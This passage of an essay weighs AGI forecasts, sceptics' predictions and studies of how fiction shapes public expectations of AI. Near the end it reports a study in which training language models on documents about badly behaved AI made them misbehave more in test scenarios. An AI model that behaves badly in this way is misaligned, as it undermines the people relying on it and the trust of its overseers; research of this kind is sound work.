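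At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The authors graded their own predictions, and qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously. But they published the misses, which few forecasters do. thezvi now argues that METR's findings put reality several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose, because *AI 2027* predicts how much AI will speed up the discovery of better algorithms, while METR's factor of 1.9 concerns benchmark scores. The scenario could overestimate the pace of one and underestimate the pace of the other.

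Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how many problems AI would solve in a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time could solve 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

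The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters would get 0.95, the experts 0.84, and a forecast of 50 per cent 0.25. These are poor scores for both groups, though one question is a small sample. More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, well below METR's estimate.

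Predictions about jobs have tended to fail in the other direction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs now match radiologists at finding some abnormalities, but hospitals still employ radiologists to do the rest of the job. A forecaster with a good record on test scores may therefore be no better than others at predicting when machines will do paid work, which several definitions of AGI require.

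### What sceptics said in advance

Sceptics have made testable predictions too. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program able to do so would have general intelligence and might not want to play. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted this by beating Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter's mistake is a reason to be wary of inferring general intelligence from success at a single hard task.

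In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, ordinary language models could correctly say what happens to the object. They also handled variations, such as a cup on a tray, which suggests that they weren't just repeating text about his example. The example therefore doesn't support LeCun's broader view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, though that view may still be right.

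The economist Bryan Caplan deserves credit for choosing a test that could prove him wrong. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A grades on at least five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam two months later, and Caplan soon said that he expected to lose the bet.

Marcus has a mixed record of making testable predictions. In late 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and be unreliable, and he was right. R&D World credits him with predicting that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. Many early users agreed that it was, but there is no rule for scoring "underwhelming". His warnings that scaling was running out are also hard to score, because he didn't specify how slow progress would have to be. His bet with Brundage on ten tasks is a much better test because it has a deadline and judges.

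### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is further along often accuse sceptics of rejecting a test as soon as a machine passes it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit around 1970 when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. No result could change the mind of a sceptic who rejects every test this way.

Replacing a test can still be reasonable. People who dropped chess as a test after Deep Blue's victory were learning from evidence, as Regnault did when thermometers disagreed. A sceptic who replaces a test should admit that the old prediction failed, explain what the machine lacks, name a new test before anybody has run it, and say what result would be satisfactory. Someone who says that a machine only imitates understanding, whatever it does, has made a claim that no test could refute.

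Enthusiasts, by contrast, make the definition of AGI easier to meet. Many of them dropped physical work from it when robots fell behind. Others postpone the date they predicted. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he predicted it by the end of that year or the next. Revising a forecast is good when the evidence changes, but the old forecast was still wrong.

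A claim that AGI has already arrived can't be proved wrong if it comes with no test for AGI. Brockman and Huang gave none in September. Amodei's statement that AI could become able to build its successor without human help "in the near future" describes a fairly clear event but gives no date. Earlier in the year, Brockman told an interviewer that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, but he didn't specify what the percentage measured.

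In the same interview, though, Brockman made a claim that others could check. He expected AGI "within the next couple years" and said it would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer, although he thought it would still be uneven. In the spring of 2028, researchers could draw a few hundred such tasks at random from the work of ordinary employees and have judges compare the AI's results with the employees' results. Because Brockman said "almost", he would first have to specify how many tasks the AI could fail without proving him wrong.

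## How fiction shapes what people expect of AI

Most people who hear that AGI is a couple of years away will never see a test that could confirm or refute the claim, so they have to imagine what AGI would be like. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that the public has to sort through marketing hype, science fiction and actual science. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI companies exploit a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that years of this have primed the public to respond to warnings of extinction with awe.

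Fiction may shape what people expect of AI, but films about killer robots and polls about fear of AI don't establish that it does, because people could fear AI for other reasons. Literary scholars have catalogued the stories and pollsters have recorded the beliefs, but only a few researchers have run experiments to test whether the stories change the beliefs.

### What the stories contain

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live far longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. A machine might satisfy all their desires but leave them no longer needing one another. It might also give them power over other people, and then turn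 on its owners. Which side of each pair comes true depends largely on whether people keep control.

The scheme is useful for identifying themes, but it can't show how often an ordinary viewer meets each one, because a film seen by a hundred million people and an obscure novel each count as one work. The 300 works also include non-fiction, so the hopes and fears may not come from fiction. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and writers to analyse 115 fictional AI systems. They chose the systems partly for their variety, so the sample is good for showing the range of fictional machines but poor for finding which kind is most common.

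The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and covers the English-speaking West. It finds that popular stories usually give AI a human body and tend towards utopia or disaster. AI is given a human body because film and television need actors, and because a machine that does the work of a servant or translator is easiest to show as a metal servant or translator. At one workshop, a researcher presented an analysis of subtitles from a collection of over 100,000 films, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

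The Royal Society also states that stories affect regulation, research funding and public confidence, but its evidence is thin. It points to nuclear power, where an American official promised in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter" and critics were still quoting him decades later. That was a government forecast, so it shows the harm that hype can do, not the effect of novels or films. Some participants also thought that frightening stories about radiation had helped by making the nuclear industry take safety seriously.

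### What people say they believe

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked 1,078 members of a British online panel about the eight hopes and fears, and weighted their answers to match the population. In the table, "likely", "excited" and "concerned" mean that a respondent chose one of the three most extreme points at that end of a ten-point scale.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Excited | Concerned |
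|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 8% | 38% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 8% | 51% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 11% | 30% |
| Become better company than people | 20% | 18% | 8% | 51% |
| Strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 17% | 34% |
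| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 7% | 45% |

Cave and Dihal call the last of these "uprising", but respondents read only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Someone could agree with that after reading Good, or after losing to a chess program, without expecting a rebellion. We therefore can't assume that all of the 30 per cent who thought it likely expected machines to rebel as they do in The Terminator.

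The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. They named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* six times, more than any other film, and *The Terminator* twice. Cave and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support a conclusion. People may also forget where they got an idea, so a low count doesn't rule out fiction's influence.

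There is weak evidence both for and against fiction's influence. More men than women had heard of the "uprising" idea (48 per cent against 39), which Cave and colleagues tentatively link to science fiction's long history of addressing teenage boys. But people with less education and income were less likely to have heard of it, although British tabloids regularly illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator.

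Fiction may not be the only reason people associate AI with robots. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* reports that people recognise AI more easily in a device they can see, such as a voice assistant, than in the software behind a shopping site. That would explain why Polish respondents named self-driving cars when asked for examples of AI. They also named humanoid robots, but very few people have one at home, so most respondents must have got that image from films or the news.

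*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States. About 46 per cent said they got information about AI from entertainment, almost as many as got it from the news. Only 19 per cent thought AI could take over the world, and the study found no significant link between that belief and getting information about AI from entertainment.

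Nader and colleagues reported a link between thinking that entertainment shows AI realistically and saying that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought the portrayals were realistic, 108 (24 per cent) said AI could take over, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who thought they were unrealistic. The paper calls this difference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.005. A standard test comparing only these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily produce the difference. The published figure presumably comes from a test that also included people with no opinion about realism.

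The larger differences don't suggest that films make people pessimistic about AI. Among those who took a side, 83 per cent of people who found the films' portrayals of AI realistic were optimistic about its future, compared with 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. People who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace human jobs (54 per cent against 69).

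People now base their expectations of AI on much more than films. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from a large national sample of Americans, starting in May 2023. Over roughly a year, the metaphors increasingly portrayed AI as warm and humanlike. The old films hadn't changed, so the shift probably came from using chatbots or hearing about them.

### Which came first

Even a strong link between films and beliefs wouldn't show that the films caused the beliefs. Someone who already worries about AI may choose to watch films about it. The problem is worse when the link is between beliefs and how realistic people find a film, because judging whether *The Terminator* is realistic partly means judging what AI can do. Anyone who thinks machines could take over, for whatever reason, will find the film more realistic.

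A third factor, such as interest in technology, can also produce the link. Suppose that films have no effect, and that half of 1,000 people follow technology closely. Of those 500, 80 per cent watch science fiction and 40 per cent expect computers to overtake us. Of the other 500, 20 per cent watch it and 10 per cent expect this. Within each half, viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to hold the belief. Across both halves, however, 170 of the 500 viewers hold it (34 per cent), compared with 80 of the 500 non-viewers (16 per cent). A pollster who didn't ask about interest in technology would find that viewers were about twice as likely to hold the belief, and might attribute the difference to the films.

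Nader and colleagues found that younger, more educated and male respondents were more optimistic about AI, so differences like these could plausibly explain a link between fiction and expectations of AI. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but there may be others. A better method is to decide at random who gets the story.

### Experiments with stories

Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested how fiction affects reactions to a humanlike robot in "Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots" (2015). Before meeting the robot, each of 75 people read a short story about such a robot, an information leaflet or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, so fiction can make a machine more acceptable. But an experiment with about 25 people in each group can reliably detect only a very large effect, around 0.8 standard deviations or more, and small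 experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Mara and Appel also measured reactions only on the spot, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" (2018) is closer to the public argument about dangerous AI. They asked Americans about weapons that choose their own targets, after reminding some of them of killer robots in films. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons, but this is another correlation. The study randomized only the reminder, which seems to have mattered mainly to people who had already seen many of the films. A reminder is also a weak test of a film's influence, because it can only bring back what someone has already absorbed.

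In three experiments, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris had some participants read or watch parts of dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games* ("It's the End of the World and They Know It," 2018). These participants were about 8 percentage points more likely than the others to say that radical acts such as armed rebellion could be justified. Their trust in their own government did not fall, although many people would have predicted that it would. So fiction can change political attitudes, but the change may not be the one people expect. None of the stories was about AI, and the effect may not last, since participants answered soon after reading or watching them.

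An older experiment suggests that such effects can last. In 2007 Appel and Tobias Richter reported giving 81 people either a story containing false statements about the real world or a control story. Those who read the false statements believed them more than the control group did, and the effect was larger after two weeks than immediately after reading. Appel and Richter suspect that readers remember the claim but forget that it came from a story. The same could happen with claims about AI, but the experiment was small, and people may be more wary of claims about robots than of claims about ordinary facts.

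Newer experiments test warnings about AI, though with headlines and slogans instead of fiction. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as O'Sullivan and many other critics believe. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, at least for readers' own worries. Talk of extinction could still distract politicians and journalists, who have limited time.

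*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. This is some evidence against the idea that decades of films have made the public eager to believe in a machine apocalypse. But the test was mainly about what would mobilise people, and people can believe a warning without feeling moved to act on it.

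Researchers could easily design an experiment on how fiction shapes people's ideas of AGI. They could show half of a random sample a film such as *Ex Machina* and the other half a film without robots, then ask everyone a month later whether an AGI would have to be conscious, whether it would want to escape, and how soon it might arrive. Existing studies measure eeriness, opposition to weapons and support for rebellion, and inferring people's ideas of AGI from those measures takes some guesswork.

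Audiences can question what they watch and read. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes how students used magazines, fiction and textbooks critically to think about human genetics, and found "facts in fictions and fictions in facts". In one of Nader and colleagues' focus groups, which watched clips from *Terminator 2*, only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic. That participant said it would look nothing like the films and would more likely come from a system that accidentally destroyed the world while trying to optimise some product.

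Fiction can make AI harder to believe in. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a British study of attitudes to medical AI, one participant recalled first encountering AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and taking it for "a fantasy world". Someone with that experience might dismiss a real warning because it sounds like a film. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public examine a fear and then dismiss it or take it more seriously. A good novel can do this, but surveys would be needed to show how often readers use novels this way.

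### China and the West

If stories shape expectations, countries with different stories should expect different things of AI. Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, notes that Chinese people seem more optimistic about AI than Americans, and polls support this. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

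In an October 2026 *New Scientist* piece, summarised by the Russian site 72news.ru, the American science journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz argues that the Western idea of superintelligence copies a Christian picture of the world, in which an all-powerful God rules through a class of priests. In Newitz's view, optimists and pessimists about AI resemble sects arguing about God's intentions, and science fiction supplies stories of machines that save or punish people.

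The Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God. Its gods are more like powerful neighbours with official duties, so people tend to imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a family member. In his view, the deepest Chinese fear is of being late for another industrial revolution, whereas Americans ask who will save or condemn them.

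openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* goes back to Liang Qichao's unfinished novel *The Future of New China* (1902), written when China was weak and still had an emperor. Liang imagined the country as a superpower to convince his readers that science and technology mattered. *DO AIS LONG FOR A SELF-GENERATING WORLD?* recalls an AI safety founder who began a pitch with the Golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend that in his telling comes alive and kills its makers. The writer had never heard of an equivalent while growing up in China, where the gods of childhood stories repaired the sky and the sea for human beings.

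This contrast is too simple. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), one of the most successful Chinese films ever made, a space station's computer decides to abandon the Earth, and an astronaut has to set fire to the computer. The film's success suggests that Chinese audiences enjoy stories about disobedient machines too. American stories also include many friendly robots, and the Americans in Nader and colleagues' survey associated AI with helpful robots more often than with killer ones.

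ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes another case that doesn't fit. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that society might end up with either communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game set in a city dominated by corporations. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. This fear is about who owns AI and has little to do with God or being late. He also expects to make his living as a "mecha pilot" for AI agents, a phrase from stories about giant robots. He could have developed his fear by watching his own industry, even though he describes it in terms from fiction.

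Official Chinese fears are different again. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke reports on an essay by the minister of state security that puts threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyberthreats second. The essay doesn't mention human extinction. A security minister has obvious reasons to care about stability that don't depend on fiction.

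The two countries differ in many other ways. Chinese incomes have risen quickly alongside new technology, which could make people hopeful about the next one. The people Ipsos surveys in China are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. Public criticism is also risky there. Liu broke off his description of communism because he feared censors would remove it. Comparing only two countries can't separate all these explanations. A better test would compare people within China who have seen different films, though it would have the same cause-and-effect problem as the American surveys.

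### Stories in training data

Developers train language models on text that includes stories and arguments about AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested how such text affects the models in "Alignment Pretraining" (January 2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made a model more likely to behave badly in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful weakened both effects but did not remove them. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of people, because Tice and colleagues controlled everything the models learned from. But the models were small by current standards. The extra documents were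 also synthetic, so the results don't show how much harm fiction such as *The Terminator* does.

### What researchers take from fiction

Many experts believe that fiction misleads the public. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most interviewees thought the dominant stories about AI came from science-fiction writers' imaginations rather than the state of the technology. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that nine of ten British researchers and four of eight Canadians mentioned exaggeration in public portrayals, and one complained of reporting that treats AI as if it came from films. These interviews are evidence of what experts think about the public, but they don't show what the public thinks or where the experts got their own ideas.

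The anthropologist Beth Singler makes a bolder claim about researchers. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she says that most stories about AI are by and for young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". Dihal adds that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device. But that reference may be only decoration. Showing influence would require finding a decision that the Navy would otherwise have made differently.

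Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers for a study called "What AI Researchers Read". Interviews like these can show that a novel drew someone into the field or gave them an ethical worry. They are less suited to finding out why a definition of AGI includes a particular clause, because a researcher may not know and most definitions have several authors.

The definitions themselves show little sign of fiction's influence, since most draw on psychology, the theory of computation or paid work. Good knew the science fiction of his time, but his definition makes sense without it. To show that fiction shaped a definition, one would have to find a feature that the definition's stated purpose doesn't explain. The best candidate is the assumption that AGI will arrive on a particular day, like Skynet's awakening, but the need for a date in contracts and on forecasting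 websites would explain it just as well.
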